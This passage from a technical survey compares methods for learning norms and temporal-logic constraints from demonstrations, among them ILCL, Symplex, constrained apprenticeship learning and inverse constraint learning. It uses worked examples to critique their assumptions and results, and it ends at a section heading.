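Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks with known norms:

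| Task | Norm | Demonstrations | What changes in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red; avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | Larger area; number, size and position of the regions |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | As above |
| Wiping | Avoid contact before the starting point; press firmly from there to the goal | 100 | Wavy surfaces |
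| Peg in a shallow hole | Keep the tilted peg in contact with the hole, and with the gripper's jaw until it is fully inserted | 100 | Holes tilted by 45° or 90°, up from at most 10° |

They compared it with five other methods. Three learn numerical limits on single states and actions, and two are forms of IRL that divide behavior into subtasks. All of them received the features the true norms refer to, and the two IRL methods received extra features to help them learn the reward.

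The main measure was the violation rate, the percentage of episodes in which the agent broke the true norm at any step. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task in training and earned about as much reward as the expert. On the first navigation task, its violation rate was at most 32.5%, which Cho and colleagues report as 50.4% lower than the best competitor's. Two of the methods that learn limits on single states earned high rewards in the wiping and peg tasks, but only by ignoring the norms. One IRL method broke the wiping norm in only 21% of episodes, but it earned little reward, and in new environments its agent often got stuck at the starting point.

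In the new environments, ILCL trained a fresh policy under the formula it had already learned, and it again had the lowest violation rates. Every other method broke the norm in more than 85.9% of episodes on every task, except for the IRL method on the wiping task, where it got stuck. ILCL still broke the norm in 63.3% of episodes on the peg task.

Cho and colleagues offer two explanations for this number. First, a violation rate counts an episode as failed even if the violation lasts only one time step, and the violations were small when measured by severity. Second, the Lagrange multiplier softens the constraint, so in an unfamiliar environment the agent may accept violations in exchange for a high reward. Both explanations suggest that the learned formula is better than the behavior it produced.

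Another result supports this. To test formulas separately from policies, Cho and colleagues took one learned formula for each task and examined only trajectories that satisfied it. On average across the four tasks, 7.8% of these trajectories broke the true norm, and on the peg task 11.2% did. Most of the 63.3% may therefore come from the policy learner. The comparison is not conclusive, because the paper presents these formulas as examples, and the peg formula was one of five that the method learned, one in each run.

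The comparison with other methods is also less informative than it looks. The three that learn limits on single states cannot represent "avoid blue until green", so their failure was predictable. The two IRL methods had to learn the reward that ILCL was given. The paper cites other methods that learn temporal logic constraints, usually with fixed templates or fewer operators, but doesn't test them. Its results therefore show that memory helps with norms that need it, but not how much ILCL's unrestricted search improves on a fixed template with the right shape.

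Cho and colleagues used a formula that ILCL had learned in simulation with a real robot arm. They tilted the hole by −25°, 60° and 90°, and for each angle trained a policy on the robot itself for four hours, within 10,000 steps. The arm inserted the peg at all three angles and kept it in stable contact with the hole. They present this as a demonstration and give no violation rates.

In theory, transferring a constraint to a new environment is safer than transferring a penalty. Yue et al. (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inferring constraints with a simpler method that learns a correction to the known reward. They find that the corrected reward may no longer guarantee safe behavior in the new environment, and that transferring the constraint largely avoids this problem. In the hospital, for example, a penalty of 3 is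 no longer enough after the desk moves, but a hard constraint still applies.

### Later rules as exceptions to earlier ones

A hard constraint also applies when an exception is justified. If a learner has concluded that cars must stay on the road, a recording of an expert driving onto the verge to get around an obstacle contradicts that rule. ILCL would then give the rule a fitness of zero and have to find another. Deane and Ray designed a method that keeps the rule and allows exceptions to it.

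They build on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023), which combined IRL with inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for general rules that cover a set of examples. The rules are first-order, meaning they contain variables. "No car may move to a position that is off the road" therefore applies to every position on every map, unlike a list of forbidden cells, which applies to only one map. Baert and colleagues extracted compact sets of such rules from human behavior in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a traffic simulator.

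Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, start with an MDP, including its reward, and a set of expert trajectories. Their method repeats four steps:

1. A neural network learns a policy that maximizes the reward minus the current penalties.
2. The method looks for an action that this policy considers best in some state but that the expert never took there.
3. A logic program called ACUITY generalizes this example, together with earlier ones, into a rule.
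4. Every combination of state and action that the rule covers receives a penalty, and rules learned later carry larger penalties.

The second step applies the idea of forgone reward to one action at a time. The fourth step sets the weights, so the order in which the method learns the rules determines which takes priority when they conflict.

In a simulated traffic grid, the method learned that a car must not leave the road or enter a junction at a red light. Deane and Ray then added demonstrations from a larger grid, where a pothole blocked the road. The method learned a further rule about how to move when directly in front of a pothole, without discarding the road rule or starting again. Because the pothole rule came later, it had the larger penalty, so the car incurred the smaller penalty for leaving the road and drove past the pothole. If the rules had been hard constraints, the car could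 not have reached its goal.

Whether an exception works depends on the size of the penalties as well as their order. Suppose the penalty is 10 for each step off the road and 20 for breaking the pothole rule. A detour with one step off the road has a penalty of 10, so the car takes it. A detour with three such steps has a penalty of 30, so a car that compares only these penalties drives into the pothole, although the pothole rule has the higher weight. Deane and Ray's larger penalties for later rules rank the rules only if each penalty exceeds the largest possible total from the earlier rules.

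The order of learning is also an odd source for the weights, because when the method learns a rule may have nothing to do with how important the rule is. Giving later rules larger weights makes sense for exceptions, since people usually learn a general rule before they learn when it does not apply. But if a car learned not to hit pedestrians and later learned not to cross a solid line, the penalty would be larger for crossing the line. Even if the demonstrations showed experts crossing lines to avoid pedestrians, the method would not set the weights from those choices, unlike inverse norm conflict resolution.

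ACUITY lets users correct such results by rejecting a proposed rule, pointing the search toward a relevant concept, or supplying an example that reveals an exception. For instance, a user who saw the rule about staying on the road could ask for a version that allows for potholes.

*Symplex* illustrates the method with the pothole example and reports no violation rates. A fuller version, *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025), finds that the method learns hard constraints in the traffic simulation more efficiently and accurately than existing methods. Deane's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, adds a test in the video game Pacman, where the method complied with the norms about as well as earlier systems with hand-written rules. Interacting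 with a user also produced more accurate and efficient rule sets in less time, and a formal user study confirmed these gains.

The rules cover combinations of a state and an action, so they have no memory of their own. They could express the hospital norm as "do not enter a room without permission" only if the designers had included "has permission" in the state.

### Treating every observed action as obligatory

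Scheutz and Little's supermarket agent first uses only the demonstrations to classify actions as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. It then uses the reward to choose among the permitted actions. An action stays obligatory in a state until a demonstrator takes a different action there.

These limits are as strict as the demonstrations allow, so more demonstrations can only relax them. The agent can therefore learn incrementally: when a new demonstrator takes a different path, it has to reconsider only the states in which the two disagree. The agent can also outperform its demonstrators. If one takes a detour on the way to the baskets and another on the way to the checkout, the agent can combine the better half of each trip.

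The limits speed up learning and can also prevent the violations that an ordinary learner commits while it explores. Scheutz and Little found that such a learner could violate norms more than 50 times per episode early in training on the full shopping task. The simulation monitors 12 norms, including bans on colliding with other shoppers, leaving a cart unattended and putting food back on the wrong shelf.

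Some of the learned obligations, however, may only reflect the reward. Inverse constraint learning would exclude these, because a shopper who takes the shortest path to the baskets provides no evidence of a norm. All 1,000 demonstrations of that walk came from one trained agent, so an action that is the only one observed in a state may just be that agent's habit. Scheutz and Little did not check how many of the 278 obligations on the walk would remain after removing the actions that the reward already explains.

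Strict limits on single states do not guarantee compliance either. In the hospital, every demonstrator asks on its first visit to the hall and enters on a later one. The agent sees two actions in the same state, concludes that both are permitted, and uses the reward to choose between them. Asking would return only 8.1 even if it always succeeded, so the agent enters without asking and breaks a norm that every demonstrator followed. Scheutz and Little state that no action within the learned limits can violate a norm if actions never fail, but this holds only if the state contains all the history that the norm depends on.

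They reduce the problem by learning separate limits for each subtask. If "get permission" and "deliver the medicine" were different subtasks, entering the room would be forbidden during "get permission". But the agent does not learn this division from the demonstrations. In the supermarket, a plan supplied the subtasks.

A further algorithm looks for more general obligations, expressed in temporal logic:

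1. Find the locations that all recorded trajectories visit, in order.
2. Compare the facts that are true at each of these locations with those at the next.
3. For every fact that has changed, propose an obligation to bring about that change eventually.

Scheutz and Little applied the algorithm to two recordings of the full shopping task, one of a shopper buying chicken and one of a shopper buying lettuce. Both shoppers passed the baskets, the checkout and the exit. The algorithm inferred that a shopper must eventually hold a basket, put something in it, pay and be at the exit.

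These are stages of the task more than norms. The demonstrator received a reward of 100 for completing subtasks such as reaching a shelf, picking up an item and paying, so the reward is enough to explain why both recordings contain them. Of the 12 norms in the simulation, only the one against shoplifting resembles anything on the list. It forbids leaving with food before paying for it, a precedence rule like the hospital's, and "eventually pay" is a weaker requirement. A shopper who carried food out of the store and came back to pay would satisfy "eventually pay". That shopper would also satisfy the nested version that Scheutz and Little propose, in which paying has to follow getting a basket, because neither formula restricts when the shopper may leave.

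For comparison, Scheutz and Little also ran maximum entropy IRL on the walk to the baskets. It took about 50 hours and recovered a reward similar to the one they had used. They conclude that this reward has no value for learning norms. They did not combine the two results, but the reward could have helped interpret the 278 obligations, since an observer who knew it could have set aside those that merely follow the shortest path.

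## Learning the reward, with the norms given or learned alongside it

If Scheutz and Little had combined the limits they learned with the reward they recovered, the result would have been a form of constrained apprenticeship learning, which means learning how to behave from an agent that sought reward within limits. This phrase describes the problem but is not an established name for it. Researchers in this area write of IRL with "side information", apprenticeship learning guided by temporal logic, or constrained inverse optimal control, in which the demonstrator minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a reward. Readers cannot tell from these names which parts a method learns. For example, Kasenberg and Scheutz call their method apprenticeship learning although it involves no reward.

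### A known formula as side information

Sometimes the rule is written down and only the goal is unclear. Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017) developed a method for this case in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*. It takes an MDP without rewards, a set of demonstrations, a list of reward features, and a formula stating the rule, and learns how much each feature counts toward the reward.

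The formula must be co-safe, which means that any sequence satisfying it is certain to do so after finitely many steps, whatever happens later. "Not inside U permission" is co-safe because a robot that stays outside until permission is granted has satisfied it, whatever the robot does next. The weaker version with W is not co-safe, because a robot that waits outside forever without permission satisfies it, but no finite number of steps is enough to guarantee this. For the same reason, the method cannot use "always avoid obstacles", but it can use "avoid obstacles until you reach the goal".

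The method first builds the product MDP, so that the reward and the policy can depend on the status of the formula. It then models the demonstrator with a softened policy based on long-run values, and looks for the feature weights θ that maximize

log Pr(demonstrations | θ) + μ · g(y)

Here y lists the probability of satisfying the formula from each starting state, g increases with these probabilities, and μ sets their weight. The first term is ordinary IRL, and the second also applies in parts of the world that no recording covers.

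In the hospital example, the second term favors rewards that make the robot ask for permission, because asking more often raises the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose the robot asks with probability x whenever it is in the hall without permission, and otherwise enters. Asking succeeds with probability 0.8, so the probability y of satisfying the formula solves y = x(0.8 + 0.2y). This gives about 44% for x = 0.5, 88% for x = 0.9, and 99% for x = 0.99.

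But this learner can adjust only the reward, so the formula's effect has to appear there. For the robot to ask 99% of the time, the long-run value of asking must exceed that of entering by ln 99, or about 4.6. Under the original reward, entering was ahead by about 2.1. The learned reward must shift the difference by at least 6.7 in favor of asking, and the size of the shift depends partly on μ, which the designer chose. The learned reward is therefore not a clean estimate of what the demonstrator wanted apart from the rule.

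Wen and colleagues tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to visit two green cells. They compared ordinary IRL, IRL on the product MDP, and IRL on the product MDP with the second term. Both additions raised the probability that the learned policy completed the task. They describe the calculated value of y as a formal guarantee. The designer knows this value before the robot moves, even for starting points outside the recordings, but it may not be close to one, and the calculation relies on correct transition probabilities.

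### Rewards made from given formulas

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, use given formulas to judge the demonstrations themselves. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to continuous quantities such as distance and speed, and its robustness score measures how well a trajectory satisfies a formula. Robustness is like ILCL's severity with the sign reversed, except that it also increases with the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the formula. For example, if a robot must stay at least 1 meter from a wall and comes no closer than 1.5 meters, its trajectory has a robustness of 0.5. Their method outperformed a standard IRL baseline in grid worlds and simulated control tasks.

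In a later paper, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, the same group explains how the scores become a reward:

1. Calculate the robustness of every demonstration for every formula.
2. Build a graph with an arrow from one formula to another if the demonstrators satisfied the first one better.
3. Give each formula a weight equal to the number of formulas minus the number that rank above it, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
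4. Use the weighted robustness to rank the demonstrations. States in good demonstrations get rewards that increase along the way, and states in demonstrations that violate the formulas get negative rewards.

The paper's example has five formulas. The first ranks above the second and third, the second ranks above the fifth, and the fourth isn't ranked relative to the others. Their weights, in order, are 5, 4, 4, 5 and 3. Rescaling these with exponentials gives the first and fourth formulas about 35% each, the second and third about 13% each, and the fifth about 5%.

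These weights measure how well the demonstrators satisfied each rule, which may differ from how much they cared about it. A driver on an empty road keeps a wide distance from other cars without trying, so the distance rule gets a large weight. Inverse norm conflict resolution, by contrast, infers weights from cases in which the demonstrator had to choose between norms.

The later method also keeps improving the reward while the agent practices. It scores each new trajectory by its total robustness minus λ times the sum of the pairwise differences in robustness between formulas, with λ between 0 and 1. The penalty is meant to keep the agent from doing very well on one formula and poorly on another. For example, trajectories with robustness values of (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1) both total 4, but their differences sum to 6 and 2. At λ = 0.5 their scores are 1 and 3, so the more balanced trajectory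 scores higher.

The penalty can also make an agent prefer a trajectory that violates more formulas. Puranic and colleagues object to minimizing the differences alone because an agent should not prefer (−1, −1, −1), which violates all three formulas, to (−1, 2, −1), which violates two. But their combined score gives the first trajectory −3 and the second −6λ, so the agent still prefers the first whenever λ is above 0.5.

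Puranic and colleagues report that, on simulated robot arms, the method needs far fewer demonstrations than earlier methods. It saves computation by leaving out the automaton state, but the agent then cannot follow rules like the hospital's unless its own state records permission. Since the reward is built entirely from the formulas, it does not include any goal that the designers left out of them.

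### Learning a formula and a cost together

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, treat both parts as unknown. They assume that the demonstrator chose a trajectory with a low cost among those that satisfy a formula, so the formula is a hard constraint. The method can learn three things:

- the structure of the formula, meaning its operators and how they connect the propositions
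- the region where each proposition is true, such as the position and size of a box around a cup
- the weights in the cost function, such as how much distance counts against turning

The method requires a model of how the robot moves, the starting point of each demonstration, the number of propositions, the shape of their regions and the terms that make up the cost. It also needs a bound on how much the demonstrator's cost exceeded the lowest possible cost. It doesn't need examples of violations, which could be dangerous to record if they involve spilling a drink or hitting an obstacle.

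The formulas use a version of LTL with time limits on the operators. They can express "not inside U permission", and Chou and colleagues add a shorthand for rules of this form.

#### Finding a region from a bend in the path

In one of the simplest tests, a robot moves from (−1, 1) to (3, 4) in eight steps. On the way it must enter a box spanning x = 1 to 3 and y = −2 to 2. The straight line passes above the box, so the robot bends its path at the corner (1, 2). If the cost is the sum of the squared step lengths, it is 3.125 for the straight line and 3.25 for the detour.

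The method analyzes the bend with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold for a trajectory if no small change can lower its cost without breaking a constraint. The four steps before the bend are each (0.5, 0.25), and the four after it are each (0.5, 0.5). Moving the bend upward would lower the cost at a rate of 0.5 per unit, so a constraint must prevent this move. The KKT conditions represent the constraint's effect by a multiplier, which can be nonzero only if the trajectory touches the constraint. The box must therefore have an edge at y = 2.

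Moving the bend slightly left or right would not lower the cost, so this demonstration does not locate the left edge. The method can locate other edges only if other demonstrations bend there. In the actual test, it recovered the box exactly. An earlier program, TeLEx, searches for regions that the demonstrations fit tightly, and it returned different boxes in different runs.

If several boxes remain possible, the method can identify the points that lie inside all of them. Chou and colleagues prove that these points are in the true region if the formula's structure and the cost are known and the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions. A robot that needs to enter the region can then aim for one of these points.

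#### Finding the structure from cheaper alternatives

The KKT conditions compare a trajectory only with small variations of itself. That is too little to learn the structure of a formula, because even "always true" can pass. Chou and colleagues therefore assume that each demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible cost. Any trajectory that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must then violate the true formula. The search proceeds as follows:

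1. Propose a formula and regions that fit the demonstrations, starting with the shortest formulas.
2. For each demonstration, look for a trajectory that satisfies this formula and is cheap enough to count as a counterexample.
3. If there is one, require all later formulas to exclude it, and return to step 1.
4. If no formula of the current length works, allow one more symbol. Stop when a formula has no counterexamples.

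In the box example, the straight line is a counterexample to "always true", so the next formula has to exclude it, as "eventually in the box" does. Cho and colleagues' ILCL applies the same idea to a known reward and gets its counterexamples from a trained policy.

The size of δ determines which norms the search can detect. The journal version, *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (2021), estimates δ from repeated attempts at the same task. In 25 imperfect runs of the box task, the lowest cost was 3.274. Fitting a statistical distribution to all 25 costs put the lowest possible cost at 3.248, which gives δ = 0.008. The true value was about 0.007. The method needs a slight overestimate, because too small a δ could make it reject the correct formula.

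But if δ were above 0.048, the straight line's reward would no longer be high enough for it to count as a counterexample, and the search could accept "always true". The counterexample search cannot detect a norm if obeying it reduces the reward by less than the allowance for the demonstrator's mistakes. The estimate also assumes that the runs vary randomly and sometimes come close to the optimum. If a demonstrator makes the same unnecessary detour every time, the method may mistake the habit for a norm.

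A further check, called spec-optimality, speeds up the search. If a demonstration touches the edge of a region and ignoring that region would lower the cost, the formula must require the demonstrator's choice at that point. This excludes "visit A or B" if the robot went out of its way to visit both. It would also reveal the visit to the box when δ is too large. The check does not reveal the order of visits, since leaving out either visit violates both "A and then B" and "A and B in any order". To learn the order, the method needs a counterexample in which the reverse order has a lower cost.

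Such a counterexample may not exist in every environment. In one test, a robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal, in that order, while avoiding two obstacles. A single demonstration did not show that the coffee machine had to come before the goal, because the required order was also the most efficient. Adding a demonstration from another floor plan, where the robot doubled back to the coffee machine, was enough to find the full formula.

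When the cost is known, Chou and colleagues prove that the search returns the shortest formula under which all demonstrations are optimal, if one exists. The proof assumes that the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions and that the planner in step 2 always finds a counterexample if there is one. The planner in the experiments can miss counterexamples because its optimizer can get stuck, so the search can return a wrong formula.

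#### When the cost is unknown too

The KKT conditions can also include unknown cost weights. If the cost is a weighted sum of known terms, the solver can look for the weights and regions at the same time. But the search for counterexamples needs a fixed cost, because it has to determine which trajectories have lower costs.

The general method therefore picks a set of weights that satisfies the KKT conditions and runs the whole search with them. If the search fails, the method discards those weights, along with all others within a chosen distance, and tries again. It could discard the true weights if that distance is too large. It may also never end, because there are infinitely many candidates. Chou and colleagues prove only that if it stops, the demonstrations are optimal under the formula and cost it returns, though another pair might fit equally well.

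For tasks that consist of visiting places in any order, spec-optimality is enough to find the formula, so the solver can determine the structure, regions and weights in a single step.

#### What the experiments covered

Only one experiment in the two papers learned all three parts:

| Task | Demonstrations | Given | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching coffee on two floor plans | 2 | regions, cost | structure |
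| Preparing a drink with a simulated arm | 2 | cost, approximate regions | structure, exact regions |
| Inspecting a building with a simulated quadrotor | 4 | form of the cost, shape of the regions | structure, regions, cost weights |
| Delivering groceries with a real arm | 1 | regions, cost | structure |

In the drink task, the arm had to press a button on a faucet, pick up a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup level once grasped. People recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality. The first formula allowed the arm to visit the button and the cup in either order and required the cup to be level only once the arm reached the customer. Using counterexamples, the method corrected first the rule about keeping the cup level and then the order.

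Chou and colleagues set δ to 0.7 here, so a counterexample's cost had to be more than 41% lower than the demonstration's. The method still found the true formula. As in inverse constraint learning, it ignored a region that both demonstrations passed through, because passing through it did not increase the cost.

The quadrotor had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. The cost had six terms, for movement in three directions and for changes in three rates of rotation, and the method was given only that each weight lay between 0.1 and 1. With one demonstration, it identified one of the regions as the building and the building as a region to visit. With two, it learned the correct formula, and with all four it also recovered the regions and the cost weights exactly, which took 44 minutes.

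As with norm weights, the demonstrations can determine only the ratios of the cost weights. Since all the true weights were 1, the top of the allowed range, the exact match in size must be partly due to that range or to the solver. The quadrotor could also visit the regions in any order, so the method could use the shortcut. Neither paper tests the general procedure for unknown costs or shows that the method can learn a cost together with a precedence rule like the hospital's.

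In the grocery task, the arm had to put a can of soup in a box, deliver the box, and then deliver a packet of crackers elsewhere. It had to keep its hand upright while it held the box. The method rejected 13 formulas and found the correct one after five minutes. The learned formula then transferred to a real arm in a room with different furniture, where a camera located the groceries.

But Chou and colleagues gave the search considerable help. They added an operator suited to the task, which combines "whenever b, also a" with "eventually b". To speed up the search, they also fixed how many copies of each operator it could use: four of the new operator, four "and", one for precedence and one "eventually". The correct formula uses all of these except the "eventually". We therefore can't infer much from the five minutes about how long a search without such hints would take.

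### Automata and two-part rewards

An automaton can record the logic of a task without a formula. In *WFA-IRL*, Wang and Atanasov (2021) learn a cost function and a weighted finite automaton from demonstrations. This kind of automaton assigns a number to each sequence of propositions instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Wang and Atanasov estimate it with spectral learning, which infers a small set of automaton states from how the beginnings and endings of sequences are paired.

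The automaton approximates the unknown logic of the task. Wang and Atanasov combine it with an MDP whose states are labeled with the propositions, then use IRL on the product to find a cost function that reproduces the demonstrator's behavior. The method learns both the automaton and the cost function, but it does not output a temporal formula.

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, also learn an automaton. They interpret the probability on each of its moves as the demonstrator's preference. For example, an underwater robot may have to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order. If the automaton gives visiting the wreck first a probability of 75%, the robot should prefer that order. The designers supply safety rules, such as avoiding coral, and the learner enforces them throughout, so the automaton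 never permits unsafe behavior.

The logarithms of these probabilities add up over a sequence, much as rewards do. But the designers supply the robot's own costs, such as energy and distance, as part of the model. Watanabe and colleagues calculate the best available compromises between preference and cost but do not choose among them. Their method does not infer from the demonstrations how much energy a preferred order is worth, which a weight comparing norms with reward would express.

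Jang and colleagues (2023) learn both parts without logic by splitting a learned reward into a task part and a constraint part. Both parts are rewards that are added together, so moving value from one to the other leaves the best behavior unchanged. The two parts are easier to tell apart in Chou and colleagues' model because a hard constraint is a different kind of thing from a cost function.

### How many methods learn both

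Of the methods described so far, only Chou and colleagues' learns both a reward, in the form of a cost, and a temporal logic formula. Wang and Atanasov's is the closest relative, with an automaton in place of the formula. No method here learns a reward together with several formulas and a weight for each. The methods in this section also differ in how much they need to know in advance:

| Method | Needs in advance | Learns |
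|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | formula, propositions, transition probabilities, reward features | reward weights |
| Puranic and colleagues | formulas and the range of their robustness | formula weights, reward, policy |
| Watanabe and colleagues | propositions, safety rules, robot's costs | automaton with preferences |
| Wang and Atanasov | MDP with labeled states | weighted automaton, cost function |
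| Chou and colleagues | robot's dynamics, number of propositions, shape of their regions, terms of the cost, bound on the demonstrator's error | formula, regions, cost weights |

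## What decides whether behavior is credited to the reward or to a norm

Chou, Ozay and Berenson can separate a formula from a cost because they assume the demonstrator never breaks the formula. If the norm has a finite weight instead, a learner has to decide how much of a detour to attribute to the norm and how much to the reward. It cannot determine this split from recordings of a single environment, so the result depends largely on the learner's assumptions.

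### A weighted norm is also a reward

On the product MDP, the violation cost adds 1 for every suspended step, discounted by γ. If the reward has the same discount factor, the two sums merge:

Return − w · Viol = Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) − w · xₜ )

where xₜ is 1 if the agent suspends step t and 0 otherwise. In product states from which the formula can no longer come true, xₜ is 1 at every step. The expression in parentheses is an ordinary reward on the product MDP, with the choice between *keep* and *suspend* as part of the action. An observer can therefore replace any reward and weighted norm with a single reward that predicts the same behavior.

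A norm can also replace part of a reward. For example, an agent that loses 1 point for every step before it reaches its goal behaves like an agent with a weight of 1 on the norm "always at the goal".

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a gate and loses 1 point per step. Crossing a lawn takes 2 steps and going round it takes 4, so without discounting, crossing is worth 8 and going round is worth 6. The robot goes round in every recording. If a penalty for crossing the lawn explains this, it must be above 2, but it could be 3 or 3,000.

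The size matters if building work lengthens the way round to 8 steps, which makes that route worth 2. With a penalty of 3, crossing is worth 5, so the robot crosses. A robot with a strict norm still goes round. The lawn may also have nothing to do with the detour. Perhaps the robot earns 3 points for reading a sensor on the way round. This table shows what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Way round takes 4 steps | Way round takes 8 steps | Lawn paved over, way round takes 4 steps |
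|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 for crossing the lawn | goes round | crosses | crosses |
| Penalty of 7 for crossing the lawn | goes round | goes round | crosses |
| Strict norm against crossing the lawn | goes round | goes round | crosses |
| Bonus of 3 on the way round | goes round | crosses | goes round |

With a goal worth 10, a penalty of 7 produces different behavior from a strict norm only if the detour takes ten steps or more. A penalty above 8 never does, because crossing is then worth less than staying at home. Each time the robot takes the detour, an observer learns a lower bound on the penalty. Only a crossing would give an upper bound, so the observer cannot conclude from recordings of perfect obedience that a norm is strict.

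A demonstrator that makes mistakes reveals more about the size of the penalty. If the robot picks each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, it goes round 73% of the time with a penalty of 3 and 99.3% of the time with a penalty of 7. But the observer has to know how prone to error the robot is, because a robot that is half as prone to error and has a penalty of 2.5 also goes round 73% of the time.

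### Learning a constraint by learning a reward

The same equivalence applies to inverse constraint learning. Its methods usually run three nested searches, one for a constraint, one for the multiplier that enforces it, and one for the best policy under both. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that the search for a multiplier is unnecessary if every positive multiple of a candidate constraint is also a candidate. A learner can then look for a cost c such that the demonstrator does well under the known reward minus c, which is IRL with part of the reward fixed in advance.

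Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated bodies, including an ant and a swimmer, most of which had to stay on one side of a line. Their best version of IRL earned more reward before the first violation than a standard method with a multiplier, and it violated the constraint less often on most measures. The results varied widely between runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that IRL is always better. They also restrict the learned cost to positive values, so it can only discourage behavior. This restriction partly decides what is credited to the reward and what to the norm, because a bonus for going round could never count as a norm.

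The learned cost equals the usual constraint up to a positive factor, and a user can reuse it as a fixed penalty or as a constraint. Suppose the method learns a cost of 3 for crossing the lawn, and in a new environment the way round takes 8 steps. If the user keeps the cost as a fixed penalty, the robot crosses. If the user treats it as a constraint and computes a new multiplier, the effective penalty rises above 6 and the robot goes round. The fixed penalty is less safe to transfer, but Yue et al. find that it takes fewer samples to learn. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the user decides whether avoiding the lawn is a preference or a rule.

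### When a known limit hides the reward

A learner that knows the norm still may not be able to identify the reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study a learner that infers only the reward, given known constraints that each limit an expected discounted cost. They prove that, for the softened policies common in IRL, a constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with a suitable penalty subtracted from the reward.

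The smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. An agent with a softened policy would pick the second action 88% of the time, but a limit allows at most 75%, so the agent picks it 75% of the time. An observer who ignores the limit calculates a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who knows the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1. It might be 2 or 20, because the agent would pick the second action 75% of the time in either case.

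Without the limit, the demonstrations would determine the reward up to a potential. An active limit (one that the agent reaches exactly) adds a further ambiguity. This matters for transfer because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a learned reward works under all slightly different transition probabilities and all limits only if it equals the true reward up to a constant.

They address this by restricting the rewards that the learner may consider. If no combination of the reward's features can reproduce a potential or the cost in the constraint, and the policy is softened in the usual way, the demonstrations determine the reward exactly. In the lawn example, a reward with a separate value for every patch of ground would not meet the first condition, because it could reproduce the lawn penalty. A reward that cannot depend on the ground underfoot would at least avoid that overlap.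 The designer's choice of features therefore decides, before the robot acts, which behavior is credited to the reward and which to the norm.

### The baseline determines what counts as evidence

When a method learns only the norm, its baseline plays a similar role. A norm rules out some of what the baseline would do. If the baseline satisfies the norm with probability p, ruling out the rest makes each recording that satisfies the norm 1/p times as probable.

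A baseline that chooses at random picks each option with probability 1/3. A baseline that seeks reward and sometimes errs crosses with probability 0.881, goes round with probability 0.119 and stays at home with probability 0.0003. The table shows how much each candidate norm multiplies the probability of one recording in which the robot goes round:

| Candidate norm | Random baseline | Reward-seeking baseline |
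|---|---|---|
| Reach the gate | 1.5 | 1.0003 |
| Keep off the lawn | 1.5 | 8.4 |
| Reach the gate and keep off the lawn | 3 | 8.4 |

When demonstrations are compared with random behavior, reaching the gate explains them as well as keeping off the lawn does, and the two together explain them better than either alone. The learned formula therefore includes the goal, as it did with "always eventually clean" in CleaningWorld. If the comparison is with reward-seeking behavior instead, reaching the gate explains almost nothing new, so the only norm left is keeping off the lawn. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same division, describing most reward functions as doing a task while not doing certain other things. Its method learns what to avoid once the reward for the task has been supplied.

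Scheutz and Little classify an action as obligatory in a state if all demonstrators took it there, without comparing the demonstrations to a baseline. In the lawn example, this rule would produce the norm "go round", and the reward would then have no effect on the choice.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also avoids assuming a reward, but its limits are less rigid. The method takes several safe demonstrators with different, unknown rewards and summarizes each one's behavior by its average features. If two behaviors stay within a limit on expected cost, any mixture of them does too, so the method permits all mixtures of the demonstrated behaviors and nothing else. For example, if one robot spends no steps on the grass and another spends two, a new robot may average one step on the grass.

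Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the mixtures of demonstrated behaviors is certain to be safe. For any behavior outside this set, there are rewards and limits under which every demonstrator acted optimally and that behavior is unsafe. A learner that assumes nothing about the reward and must guarantee safety therefore has to treat everything outside the set as forbidden. It can then only recombine what it has seen, which may work badly on a new task. With optimal demonstrations for enough different rewards, however, the method converges to the true limits.

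A learner that compares the expert with the wrong baseline mistakes preferences for norms. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) compare an expert with a reference controller that pursues the task without regard for safety. They point out that if the expert departs from this controller for a reason other than safety, the method classifies the safe states the expert skipped as forbidden. For example, if a robot goes around the lawn to read a sensor, an observer who doesn't know about the sensor would conclude that the lawn is off limits.

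Yang and Sibai call the resulting constraint conservative, which is accurate if safety is the only concern, but the constraint is wrong as an explanation of the demonstrator's behavior. Their four simulated tasks do not test for this problem, because the expert followed the same reference controller that the learner received, plus a safety filter.

### Finding norms where there are none

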